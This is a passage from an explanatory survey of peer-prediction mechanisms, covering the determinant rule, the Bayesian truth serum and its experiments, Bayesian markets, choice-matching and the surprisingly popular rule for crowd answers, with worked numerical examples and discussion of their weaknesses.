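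Schoenebeck and Yu reduce the number of questions needed by learning a function that distinguishes pairs of answers to the same question from pairs of answers to different questions. The better a function can distinguish them, the more mutual information the answers share. On average, a badly learned function can only understate this information, so agents have no reason to mislead the learner. In some settings, this method requires exponentially fewer questions than earlier ones, and it works for answers on a continuous scale, such as commuting times.

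### The determinant rule

In 2020, Kong found a way to avoid estimation altogether. The payer divides the questions into two halves and makes a table for each, counting how often agent i gave each answer while agent j gave each answer. The payment is

det(M₁) × det(M₂),

where M₁ and M₂ are the two tables. For a two-by-two table, the determinant is the product of the two counts where the agents agree minus the product of the two counts where they disagree. If an agent always gives the same answer, all the counts in each table fall in one row, the determinants are zero and so is the payment.

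The guarantee follows from how determinants multiply. If agent i misreports according to some fixed plan, the expected determinant of each table is multiplied by the same number, which lies between −1 and 1, so the expected payment is multiplied by the square of that number. For example, if agent i reversed 10% of its answers at random, its expected payment would fall to 64% of the honest amount. Misreporting has this effect whatever the peer does, so honesty is a dominant strategy, although an agent can relabel its answers without reducing its expected payment. The rule requires signals whose table of probabilities has a non-zero determinant, a stronger condition than Schoenebeck and Yu's.

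With n possible answers, each half needs at least n questions, because a table built from fewer questions always has a determinant of zero. Four questions in total are therefore enough for yes-or-no answers, but with so few, the payments are mostly luck. When paired with C, A receives 1 about 4.2% of the time, −1 about 2.8% of the time and nothing otherwise.

The next table shows A's expected payment when the payer pairs A with C. Correlated Agreement is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule here because there are only two answers.

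| Strategies | Plain matching | Dasgupta and Ghosh | Mutual information (bits) | Determinant, four questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Both always say 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A guesses, C honest | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A swaps 0 and 1, C honest | 0.38 | −0.12 | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Both swap 0 and 1 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Both say 1 if the question has an even number of letters | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |

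### Relabelling and cheap signals

None of these rules stops agents from agreeing to swap their answers. Shnayder and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because it takes coordination and earns nothing extra. The risk is greater with mutual information and the determinant rule, because a single agent can swap its answers without losing anything. The payer then has the information but may read it backwards, unless it knows the correct answer to a few questions or can rely on most agents to use words in the ordinary way.

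The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Agents who count letters earn far more than honest ones, without considering the questions at all. With two possible answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can pay at most 0.5 on average. A trick that makes agents agree perfectly and use both answers equally often earns that maximum, so honest agents with imperfect signals can never beat it. Schoenebeck and Yu call signals that agents can share with little work "cheap", and give the example of graders who check only an essay's grammar. Essay length or the colour of an image's top-left pixel would also qualify. The guarantees fail against such signals because they cover only strategies based on the signal that the payer intended, and the letter count is a different signal with a more profitable Delta matrix.

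Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*, argue that a payer is better off checking a random sample of answers against the ground truth. Suppose A will work on a question only if it gains at least 0.1 by doing so, and C answers by counting letters. The payer rewards each answer that it checks and finds correct. Without peer payments, working raises A's chance of being correct from 50% to 80%, so A works if the reward, averaged over checked and unchecked questions, is at least 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. If the payer also uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, A loses 0.5 in peer payments by abandoning the letter count, so the average reward has to be at least 0.6/0.3 = 2. In this case, adding peer payments makes the reward needed for honest work six times as large.

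### When the questions differ

Multi-question rules assume that the questions are alike before anyone looks at them and that each agent applies the same strategy to every question. The usual justification is that the payer can shuffle the questions, but an agent can still tell what kind of question it is reading.

Suppose two agents label emails from two mailboxes as spam or ordinary, and one mailbox is mostly spam while the other is mostly ordinary mail. If both agents label everything in the first mailbox spam and everything in the second ordinary, they always agree on the same email. Their labels on two different emails, each equally likely to come from either mailbox, match only half the time. They therefore earn 0.5 each without reading any emails. The payer can reduce this payment to zero by drawing the comparison emails from the same mailbox, but only if it has noticed that the mailboxes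 differ, and agents may spot differences that it has missed.

### What no rule can elicit

In *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) ask what a payer must know before any rule can work. They require honesty to earn strictly more than every alternative, including relabelling, when the other agents are honest. In their model, the payer has a list of possible probabilities but doesn't know which are the true ones.

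Every rule requires that, if the labels on agent i's answers were erased, the payer could restore them from the complete statistics of everyone's honest reports. This must hold for every possibility on the payer's list. If the list includes both a 62% match rate between A and C and a 38% one, the two cases have identical statistics once A's 0s and 1s are unlabeled. The payer then can't restore the labels, however many questions it uses. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule avoids this problem by assuming that the signals tend to agree.

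Zheng and colleagues also give an exact test for rules that score each question separately, as nearly all known rules do. An agent's signal determines what it believes about its peers' answers. For any frequency of those answers, the payer must be able to divide the possible beliefs into regions, one for each report. With two answers, the border is a cutoff, like the 65% in the restaurant example. With more answers, the regions must form a power diagram, a map with straight borders in which each belief belongs to the centre with the smallest squared distance, after a fixed adjustment for each centre. Each number that defines the map must be a linear function of the frequency of the peers' answers, plus a constant.

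This test restricts what a payer can ask for. Suppose two agents' signals are independent once the true state is fixed, and the payer is uncertain about the probabilities. Zheng and colleagues show that, under such rules, the payer cannot elicit an average or similar summary of an agent's belief unless the summary is equivalent to the whole belief. For example, to learn how many stars out of five an agent expects a film to deserve, the payer would have to ask for the probability of each of the five ratings.

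### Agents that don't maximise their average score

All the guarantees so far assume that agents care about their average score. But many payers give a bonus to everyone who scores above a threshold, or dismiss anyone who scores below one. An agent may then prefer a strategy with a lower average score but a better chance of clearing the threshold.

Suppose A and C answer two questions under Correlated Agreement, and each question serves once as the shared question and once for the comparison. If A is honest, it gets the lowest possible score, −1, when its two answers differ and C contradicts both. This happens 7% of the time. If A always says 1, its score is always 0. An agent that would lose its job for a score of −1 therefore has a reason to always say 1, even though honest answers score higher on average.

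Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, based on stochastic dominance. An honest agent must be at least as likely to reach any given score as an agent using any other strategy. Honesty is then the best choice for any agent that prefers higher scores to lower ones, whether it avoids risk, seeks it or cares only about earning a bonus. The guarantee still assumes that the peer is honest. Zhang and colleagues find that no existing rule meets the requirement without strong assumptions about the signals.

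A payer can turn the score into a lottery by rescaling it to lie between 0 and 1 and using the result as the agent's probability of winning a fixed prize. The agent then cares only about the chance of winning, which honesty maximises. Miller and colleagues had already suggested lotteries for agents who dislike risk. But a single win or loss is weak evidence of how hard the agent worked. Zhang and colleagues measure this by sensitivity, defined as how much the average score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. For plain matching over 100 questions, a single lottery cuts sensitivity to a tenth of its previous value. Dividing the questions into groups and holding a lottery for each recovers much of the loss.

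Their own rule, enforced agreement, needs no lottery. The payer decides in advance how many times each answer should appear, for example 50 ones and 50 zeros in 100 questions. If an agent reports too many ones, the payer changes randomly chosen ones to zeros until the counts match the target, then pays for each match with the peer. If A always says 1, the payer changes half of its answers to 0, and A matches C 50% of the time. If A is honest, the payer usually changes only a few answers, and A matches C about 61% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that honesty meets the stronger requirement for any target counts if there are two possible answers and the signals tend to agree.

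In one simulation, 50 agents labelled 500 items, with probabilities taken from real judgements about whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. The payer gave a bonus to agents whose scores exceeded a threshold that a quarter of them could be expected to reach. For a given level of effort, enforced agreement with this bonus cost the payer less than any of the standard rules with payments proportional to the score, and its advantage grew as the payer asked for more effort. The result applies to real people only if they respond to incentives as the model assumes.

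Enforced agreement generally loses the stronger guarantee when there are more than two possible answers. With three, the guarantee holds only if a peer is equally likely to give a particular answer whichever of the other two signals the agent has. Stochastic dominance also doesn't ensure that honesty is the best strategy in a tournament. An agent may be more likely to beat its rivals if it misreports to change how its score correlates with theirs, even if this tends to lower its own score.

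## The Bayesian truth serum

The original peer-prediction method can score a single question, but only if the payer knows how often each signal occurs. Later rules estimate those probabilities from many similar questions. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed getting the missing information from the respondents instead. In his Bayesian truth serum (BTS), each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. This second report is called a meta-prediction. Prelec designed BTS for questions about opinions, tastes and private behaviour, where only the respondent knows the true answer.

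### The formula

A respondent i who gives answer k receives

score = log₂(xₖ / yₖ) + α Σ xⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / xⱼ).

Here xₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, and yₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it (with n respondents, the nth root of the product of their predictions). The sum runs over all the answers, and pᵢⱼ is the share that respondent i predicted for answer j. The payer chooses the weight α, which must be positive.

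The first part, the information score, is positive for an answer more common than predicted. The second part, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect meta-prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose 35% of respondents answer yes and 65% answer no, and all of them predicted 25% and 75%. A yes scores log₂(0.35/0.25) = 0.485 bits. A no scores log₂(0.65/0.75) = −0.206, although it is the majority answer. With α = 1, everyone also loses 0.036 for the inaccurate meta-prediction, so the totals are 0.450 for yes and −0.242 for no.

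The gains of the 35% offset the losses of the 65%, as always happens when α = 1. The information score averages Σ xₖ log₂(xₖ/yₖ) over all respondents. Because the average logarithm of the predictions is the logarithm of their geometric mean, the prediction score averages Σ xₖ log₂(yₖ/xₖ), so the two averages sum to zero.

A group therefore can't raise its total pay by coordinating. If everyone says yes and predicts 100%, everyone scores zero, which is also the average score in an honest group. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, by contrast, agents who counted the letters in each question earned far more than honest ones. The payer has to add a participation fee, or respondents would earn nothing on average.

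### Why honesty pays

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the incentive with a question about whether people have exaggerated tax deductions. People who have done so tend to think it is more common than other people do. They therefore expect the average prediction, which includes other people's lower estimates, to be too low, so they expect the truthful answer "yes" to be surprisingly common. People who have never exaggerated likewise expect their truthful answer, "no", to be surprisingly common.

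The restaurant example, where 85% of meals are good at good restaurants and 45% at bad ones, shows the size of the effect. Diners who had a good meal predict 71% good meals among the others, and those who had a bad one predict 54%. If a large number of diners at one restaurant report honestly, their information scores in bits are:

| Diner's report | At a good restaurant | At a bad restaurant |
|---|---|---|
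| Good meal | +0.318 | −0.436 |
| Bad meal | −1.046 | +0.553 |

A diner who had a bad meal thinks there is a 21% chance that the restaurant is good. This diner believes that most people had good meals, but would still score 0.211 bits on average by reporting the bad meal and −0.274 by claiming a good one. A diner who had a good meal expects to score 0.057 bits by telling the truth and −0.493 by lying. The payer can calculate the scores without knowing any of these probabilities.

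The argument extends to any number of answers. Suppose a respondent holds opinion k and considers claiming opinion j. If everyone else is honest and the population is large, honesty raises the respondent's expected score by

D(whole population) − D(one peer),

where D measures how far the beliefs of somebody with opinion k differ from those of somebody with opinion j. It is the relative entropy, Σ P(s | k) log₂[P(s | k) / P(s | j)]. In the first term, s is the true division of opinion in the population, and in the second it is one peer's opinion. One peer is only a small sample of the population, and beliefs about a sample can't differ more than beliefs about the population it comes from, so the gain is never negative. For the diner with the bad meal it is 0.584 − 0.099 = 0.485 bits.

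Under the original peer-prediction method, which compares one report with one other, this diner gained only the second term, 0.099, from honesty. Because BTS uses the whole population, it also gives diners a stronger reason to eat the meal. With α = 1, a diner who skips it expects to score 0.192 bits less than one who eats and reports honestly. If eating the meal is 10 cents' worth of trouble, the payer must offer about 52 cents per bit, compared with $2.90 under the earlier method.

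People seem to treat their own opinions as evidence about others. In a 1977 experiment that Weaver and Prelec describe, students willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign gave higher estimates of how many others would agree than unwilling students did. Psychologists first called this a "false consensus" effect. Robyn Dawes later argued that it is rational, because one's own choice is a sample of one.

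### What the proof assumes

All respondents must start from the same beliefs, so that their meta-predictions differ only because their opinions do. Suppose a diner correctly believes that half of restaurants are good, but knows that everyone else thinks only a fifth are. The others then predict so many bad meals that another one is no longer surprising. After a bad meal, this diner expects a score of −0.165 bits for an honest report and −0.034 bits for claiming the meal was good, so the diner does better by lying.

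Respondents must also have no relevant information beyond their own opinion. Suppose a diner had a bad meal but knows from a friend in the kitchen that the restaurant is good. The table shows that this diner does better by lying, since claiming a good meal scores 0.318 bits and telling the truth scores −1.046. The same problem arises whenever respondents know that they are unusual.

The population must be large, and how large depends on beliefs that the payer doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three agents who each have a high or a low signal. An agent with a high signal believes that another agent's signal is high with probability 0.764. In a large population, this agent's expected score is 0.191 for honesty and −0.243 for lying (using natural logarithms). With only two other agents, the expected scores are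 −0.450 for honesty and 0.298 for lying. In each comparison, the payer leaves out two of the three agents, so the actual and predicted shares both come from the remaining one. To avoid shares of zero, the payer sets the actual share of high answers to two thirds if that agent answers high and one third if it answers low. The agent predicts a share of 76% if its signal is high and 34% if it is low, so the actual share of high answers is always below the predicted share.

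Even if all three assumptions hold, honesty is only an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy.

### Small groups and more than two answers

Witkowski and Parkes's robust version works for any group of three or more when there are two possible answers. It still requires shared prior beliefs, which the payer needn't know. To score agent i, the payer picks two other agents, j and k, and takes these steps:

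1. It starts with yⱼ, agent j's prediction of the share of high answers.
2. It moves that prediction up by δ if agent i answered high, and down by δ if agent i answered low, where δ is the smaller of yⱼ and 1 − yⱼ.
3. It scores the adjusted prediction against agent k's answer.
4. It scores agent i's own meta-prediction against agent k's answer and adds the two scores.

Both scores use a quadratic rule that pays 2y − y² if agent k answered high and 1 − y² if agent k answered low, where y is the prediction. Under this rule, an agent choosing between two predictions does best with the one closer to its belief. If an agent also learned agent j's signal, it would always put the probability that agent k answered high above yⱼ if its own signal was high, and below yⱼ if its own signal was low. Answering honestly therefore moves the prediction toward this belief.

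Suppose agent i has a high signal, agent j has a low one and predicts 0.339, and agent k has a high one. Agent i's honest answer raises that prediction to 0.678 and earns 0.896. Agent i's meta-prediction of 0.764 earns 0.944 more. Averaged over the other agents' possible signals, the answer earns 0.79 if agent i is honest and 0.664 if it lies. The total is always between 0 and 2, so no agent ever owes money. The original score has no lower limit, because a respondent who predicts zero for an answer that somebody gives scores minus infinity.

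Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, extend the robust version to more than two answers in small groups. One way to do this is to pay an agent only if its answer matches a peer's, and to make the payment larger the less the peer expected that answer:

payment = 1 / (the share the peer predicted for the answer) if the two answers match, and 0 otherwise.

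If the peer is honest, an honest agent expects a score of exactly 1, because its chance of a match equals the share that a peer with the same answer predicts for that answer. A liar expects less, provided that the people who hold each opinion predict a higher share for it than anyone else does. In the earlier essay-grading example, a grader who finds an essay fair expects 1 from saying so and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 from calling it poor. The rule therefore distinguishes the two grades, which Correlated Agreement could not do. The agent's own meta-prediction needs a separate proper score.

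In other work, Witkowski and Parkes also drop the assumption that agents share a prior, by asking each agent for a prediction both before and after it gets its signal. This method suits product reviews but not opinion polls, where respondents already hold their opinions when the payer first asks.

### Understating the predicted share

An answer's information score rises when its predicted share falls, so respondents can gain by predicting too low a share for their own answer. A single respondent in a large survey has little to gain, because one prediction barely moves the average and a wrong one lowers the respondent's score for accuracy. A group can gain more by coordinating. In the first example, if the 35% who answer yes agree to predict 10% for yes instead of 25%, its predicted share drops from 25% to 18%. Each member loses an extra 0.292 bits for inaccuracy but gains 0.463 bits in information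 score, so each member's total rises from 0.450 to 0.621. The total for each person who answers no falls from −0.242 to −0.334.

Only the prediction score protects against this tactic. Understatement costs respondents little if the payer chooses a small α, and nothing if the payer leaves out the prediction score. Weaver and Prelec left it out when they paid respondents 1.5 times their information score, although their respondents probably didn't know enough about the formula to take advantage.

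The geometric mean makes the problem worse because it is sensitive to extreme predictions. If one respondent in a hundred predicts 0.01% and the others predict 25%, the geometric mean falls to 23.1%, while an ordinary average falls only to 24.8%. A single prediction of zero would make the information score infinite. Somebody who controls several accounts can use some to make extreme predictions and others to collect the reward, particularly if the payer never charges anyone for a negative score. Weaver and Prelec point out that the payer can take meta-predictions from a small random sample of respondents and only answers from the rest. That saves effort but gives each person in the sample more influence over everyone's pay.

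### Claims to recognise invented names

Researchers usually can't check whether an opinion is honest, so Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised, and invented a third of the items. In their first experiment, 133 people went through 72 items. Some were told that the scoring rewarded honesty and that the top third would earn $25. The control group was asked to be honest, and a random third got $25. Half the people in each group could also earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

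A second experiment, with 117 students, paid by the item and showed respondents after each one what both answers were worth. The bonus for claiming to recognise an item was 25 cents. The average percentages of items that people claimed to recognise were:

| Items | Control | Control with bonus for claims | BTS | BTS with bonus for claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, first experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
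| Real, first experiment | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| Invented, second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |
| Real, second experiment | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |

BTS reduced false claims, had little effect on claims about real items, and almost cancelled the effect of the bonus. In the first experiment, however, respondents saw their scores only at the end, so the improvement may have come from being told that honesty paid. The second experiment offers some evidence that the payments themselves mattered. Among respondents who had both BTS and the bonus, the rate of false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the course of the survey.

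In a third experiment, Weaver and Prelec left out the explanation. They told 27 people only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier respondents, and used fixed scores from the second experiment. Overall, these people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the earlier control group and 13% in the BTS group. By the last quarter of the survey, they made fewer false claims than either earlier group. This is the best evidence that people respond to the payments without being told to be honest. But the sample was small, Weaver and Prelec did not assign people at random between this group and the earlier ones, and respondents could learn from the feedback, which they could not do in a one-off survey.

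BTS also did better than a signed oath to tell the truth. When people received a 15-cent bonus for each item they claimed to recognise, those who had signed the oath claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those paid by BTS. In a fifth experiment, people voted on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to a public arts agency. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical. When Weaver and Prelec added BTS payments to the hypothetical vote, 47% were in favour. These respondents had no feedback on their scores, so being told that honesty would earn them more may have been enough to change their votes.

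The first experiment also showed that BTS depends on other people's honesty. Weaver and Prelec calculated the BTS scores that the group receiving only the bonus for claims would have had. So many people in that group claimed to recognise invented items that false claims would have earned 0.23 on average, and honest denials only 0.08.

### Coins, dice and sensitive questions

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked thousands of online workers to toss a coin five times and report the results, and paid them a cent for each head they reported. In the control group, 43% of reported tosses were tails. The figure was 47% among workers told that an algorithm would measure their honesty and that the top third would win 50 cents. These workers did not see their scores, and Frank and colleagues concede that the threat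 of such an algorithm may explain the whole improvement.

The theory supports that reading. A fair coin gives its owner no information about other people's tosses, so an honest worker would predict the same share of heads whichever side came up, and the equilibrium argument gives no reason to report honestly. Workers who reported more heads did predict more heads. Frank and colleagues take this as support for the score's central assumption, but it may just mean that people who lied expected others to lie.

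A second experiment paid people more for reporting higher dice rolls. One of the two BTS groups could see each answer's current score while choosing. A chi-square measure of the distance from honest reporting was 387 in the control group, 148 with hidden scores and 101 with visible ones. Most of the improvement occurred even with hidden scores, and the difference between the two BTS groups was not statistically significant. Frank and colleagues also found that higher fixed pay didn't make people more honest.

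As Frank and colleagues mention, researchers had already used BTS in a survey to estimate how common questionable research practices are. The survey went to 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States, and 2,155 responded. Because it was anonymous, the researchers promised to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice. In the BTS group, the size of the donation depended on the respondents' scores, and the instructions linked to Prelec's article. Respondents in this group admitted to an average of 36.6% of the practices, excluding falsification of data, compared with 33.0% in the control group. 35.0% admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, compared with 27.0% of the control group. Admissions of falsifying data were 1.7% and 0.6%. Only two of the ten differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nobody saw a score while answering,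 so the survey can't separate the effect of the payments from that of the message in the instructions.

More recent tests are less favourable. For *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They asked 877 people whether they agreed with ten statements on sensitive subjects such as sexism and age, and expected BTS to make people admit to more unpopular views. Instead, people in the BTS groups agreed with such statements less, by about a third of a standard deviation. Paying half of the bonus midway, to show that the promise was real, made no difference. The respondents may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Or Neville and Williams may have misjudged which answers were unpopular, in which case lower agreement could be honest. They report that an earlier preregistered test, Schoenegger and Verheyen's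 *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, also failed to replicate a positive result.

The experiments with invented names are the strongest evidence for BTS, because the honest answer is known and people could observe the payments. For sensitive questions, where researchers most want such a tool, the evidence is mixed and mostly shows how people respond to being told that honest answers earn more.

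### Bayesian markets and choice-matching

Two later methods use the same link between people's opinions and their expectations of others, but are easier to explain to respondents. Aurélien Baillon proposed Bayesian markets in 2017 for yes-or-no questions. The payer creates an asset whose value is the share of respondents who answer yes. People who answer yes may only buy it, and people who answer no may only sell it. The payer draws a price at random and trades only if most of those who answered yes want to buy at that price and most of those who answered no want to sell.

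Suppose the question is whether the diner had a good meal, and the price is 0.63. A diner who had a good meal expects the asset to be worth 0.71 and gains 0.08 on average by buying. A diner who had a bad meal expects it to be worth 0.54 and gains 0.09 on average by selling, but would lose 0.09 on average by claiming a good meal and buying. If the price were 0.40, every diner would want to buy and some would lie to be allowed to, but the payer would cancel the trade because the sellers would be unwilling. Respondents only decide whether to trade, so they don't have to state percentages. However, trade takes place only at prices between 0.54 and 0.71. If all prices from 0 to 1 are equally likely, this happens 18% of the time, so the incentive is weak unless the payer raises the stakes.

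Choice-matching, which Prelec and three co-authors proposed in 2019, works with any number of answers. Each respondent answers the question and does a second task that the payer can score, such as predicting what share of respondents will give each answer. Respondents receive a weighted average of their own score on this task and the average score of the other people who gave the same answer. They therefore want to be grouped with the people they expect to score best, who should be those who share their opinion.

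If the task uses the logarithmic score, a diner with a bad meal expects other honest diners with bad meals to score −0.996 and those with good meals to score −1.096. These scores match those in the original peer-prediction method, but here the payer takes the implied forecast from people who gave the same report instead of calculating it. The formula doesn't divide by predicted shares, so nobody can profit by lowering an answer's predicted share.

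Choice-matching still depends on shared beliefs. The diner who knows that everyone else is too pessimistic would again do slightly better by claiming a good meal. Choice-matching scores also don't balance automatically, as BTS scores do. If everyone says that the meal was good and predicts 100%, everyone gets the highest possible score, zero, while honest diners average −0.912. The payer can remove this advantage by subtracting the average score across respondents from each payment.

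## The surprisingly popular rule for choosing an answer

The Bayesian truth serum pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) collect the same two reports, an answer and a meta-prediction, but use them to select an answer when the correct one is unknown. Their surprisingly popular (SP) rule pays nobody and can overrule the majority.

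For each answer k, the organiser of the vote calculates

surprise = xₖ − ȳₖ,

where xₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k and ȳₖ is the ordinary average of the shares they predicted for it. The rule selects the answer with the largest surprise.

### The Philadelphia question

If you ask a group of people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most say yes, probably because they know it as a large and historic city in that state. A minority say no, probably because they know that the capital is Harrisburg. Most people also say yes when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and this time they are right. Prelec and colleagues give a simplified model of the two questions in which the votes and the voters' confidence are identical:

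| | Philadelphia (correct answer: no) | Columbia (correct answer: yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
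| Majority vote | yes | yes |
| SP rule | no | yes |

The predictions follow from Bayes' rule. In the Philadelphia model, 95% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% would vote yes if it weren't, which is the actual case. Respondents know both percentages but not whether Philadelphia is the capital. A yes voter, who thinks there is a 67% chance that it is, predicts 0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67% = 86% yes votes. A no voter puts that chance at 17% and predicts 71%. The average prediction is 81% yes votes, but the actual share is 67%. No therefore gets 14 points more of the vote than predicted, so the SP rule selects it.

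Taking voters' confidence into account doesn't solve the problem. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence gives yes for both questions. Choosing the answer whose supporters are most confident gives no for both, which is wrong for Columbia. Prelec and colleagues prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the correct answer, because the same votes and confidence can arise whichever answer is true.

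Real answers show the same pattern. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, describe Prelec and colleagues' data on whether Seattle is the capital of Washington. Of the respondents, 68% said yes, but they predicted on average that 89% would, so the rule correctly selected no.

### How the minority reveals itself

With two possible answers, the SP rule is equivalent to a weighted vote in which each person's weight is the share of respondents they expect to disagree with them. In the Philadelphia model, a yes voter expects 14% to disagree and a no voter expects 71%, so each no vote counts about five times as much as each yes vote. The weighted totals per 100 people are 67 × 0.14 = 9.4 for yes and 33 × 0.71 = 23.4 for no.

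People who know about Harrisburg realize that many others may not, so they expect to lose the vote, whereas people who have only heard of Philadelphia have no reason to expect much disagreement. If the no voters had expected 80% of people to agree with them, the average predicted share of yes votes would have been 64%, below the actual 67%, and the rule would have wrongly selected yes.

Prelec and colleagues prove that the SP rule selects the correct answer under these conditions:

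- The question has two possible answers, and some people vote for each.
- Once the correct answer is fixed, each person's evidence is an independent draw from the same distribution.
- Everyone knows how likely each piece of evidence is under each answer, shares the same prior beliefs and applies Bayes' rule.
- Everyone votes for the answer they find more likely and reports an honest prediction.
- The group is so large that chance no longer affects the vote shares.

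The proof has two steps. First, people who vote no find that answer more likely than the shared prior does, so by Bayes' rule no votes must be more common when no is true. Second, nobody is sure which answer is true, so each person's prediction lies between the share of no votes expected if the answer is yes and the share expected if it is no. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) states the resulting order, which for the Philadelphia model is

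5% < 14% < 29% < 33%.

Suppose the correct answer is no. Four quantities then run from lowest to highest: the share of no votes if the answer were yes, the yes voters' prediction of the no share, the no voters' prediction, and the actual share of no votes. The average prediction always falls between the lowest and highest of these, so the correct answer always gets a larger share of the votes than predicted.

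The conclusion can hold even when respondents make some mistakes. If people predict the vote they would expect if the answer they consider more likely were correct, instead of allowing for both answers, the correct answer still gets more votes than predicted. If everyone predicts an even split, the rule selects the majority answer.

With three or more answers, several can exceed their predictions, and the one with the largest surprise need not be correct. Prelec and colleagues therefore use a different score for each answer k:

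V(k) = xₖ × Σ [ share that k's voters predict for i / share that i's voters predict for k ],

where the sum runs over all the answers i, including k itself. The answer with the highest score is correct if each answer has one type of evidence that leads people to vote for it, and if people who vote for an answer find it more likely than other voters do. For Philadelphia, yes scores 0.67 × (1 + 14/71) = 0.8 and no scores 0.33 × (1 + 71/14) = 2, so no wins again.

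### When the minority is misinformed

The rule gives extra weight to people who expect others to disagree with them, whether or not they are right. Suppose 100 people answer the Columbia question. Seventy say yes and predict that 90% of the group will say yes. The other thirty have read an article falsely claiming that the state government has moved to Charleston. They say no, but they know few people have seen the article, so they predict 80% will say yes.

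| | Yes (correct) | No |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 70% | 30% |
| Average prediction | 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87% | 13% |
| Surprise | −17 points | +17 points |

The majority is right, but the SP rule selects "no". With the same predictions, any misinformed group larger than about 11% of respondents would cause this error. The votes and predictions look much like those for Philadelphia, so the organiser can't tell from them whether the minority has inside knowledge or a false belief.

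The theorem doesn't apply here because the thirty misjudge their evidence. They treat the article as a sign that the capital has moved, but it would have circulated even if the capital hadn't moved. Prelec and colleagues accept that misleading evidence can produce a wrong answer, and claim only that the rule finds the answer best supported by the evidence respondents have. They suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence", which makes the result easier to interpret but doesn't correct the false belief.

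### The 2017 experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on four kinds of question:

| Questions | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 50 on state capitals, used three times | 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students and 33 people from MIT |
| 80 true-or-false trivia statements | 39 workers on Mechanical Turk |
| 80 photographs of skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists, who each judged 60 |
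| 90 artworks, worth more or less than $30,000, used twice | 20 MIT graduate students and 20 art professionals |

Across all 490 items, the SP rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the items where respondents also gave their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. (Prelec and colleagues count 290 such items, although the three studies they list add up to 210.) The SP rule also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but this difference could be due to chance.

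The artworks show how the rule corrects a shared bias. Most people know that expensive works are rare, so they guess low when they don't recognise a work. The average professional had a 30% chance of correctly calling a $100,000 work expensive, but the majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time, because the same background knowledge affected every vote. Respondents also predicted few votes for the high price, so the SP rule needed only about 25% of the votes to call a work expensive, instead of the 50% needed under majority voting.

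The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on trivia. When predictions are near 50%, the rule can rarely overturn a majority, and the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia items, compared with 22% of items in the other studies.

The choice of questions also favoured the rule. Every state-capital question named the state's most populous city, which invites the Philadelphia mistake. Prelec and colleagues used pilot surveys to choose trivia questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. The rule has fewer errors to correct when majorities are usually right, so these percentages don't show how much it would help with ordinary questions.

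Small studies can easily miss a real advantage of the SP rule over majority voting. In simulations with ideal respondents, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%, while the SP rule was almost always right in large groups. But with 50 questions and 30 respondents, the SP rule was significantly better than majority voting in only 392 of 1,000 simulated studies.

### Predicting games and elections

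Later tests that asked people to predict future events are less favourable to the rule. Nobody can know who will win next week's game in the way that some people know a state capital. Lee and colleagues asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers each week to predict the winners of American football games, covering 256 games in all. They analysed only the workers who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", an average of 18 a week, and reported that the SP rule predicted 174 games correctly, against 172½ for the majority of the same people.

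That result came from a coding error. In a correction, Lee, Danileiko and Vi lowered the SP total to 170, slightly below the majority's. The rule still beat 69 of 94 media experts and a statistical rating system that predicted 164½ games correctly. But Lee and colleagues had chosen the knowledgeable group after looking at the data, and the results were much worse when they included everyone.

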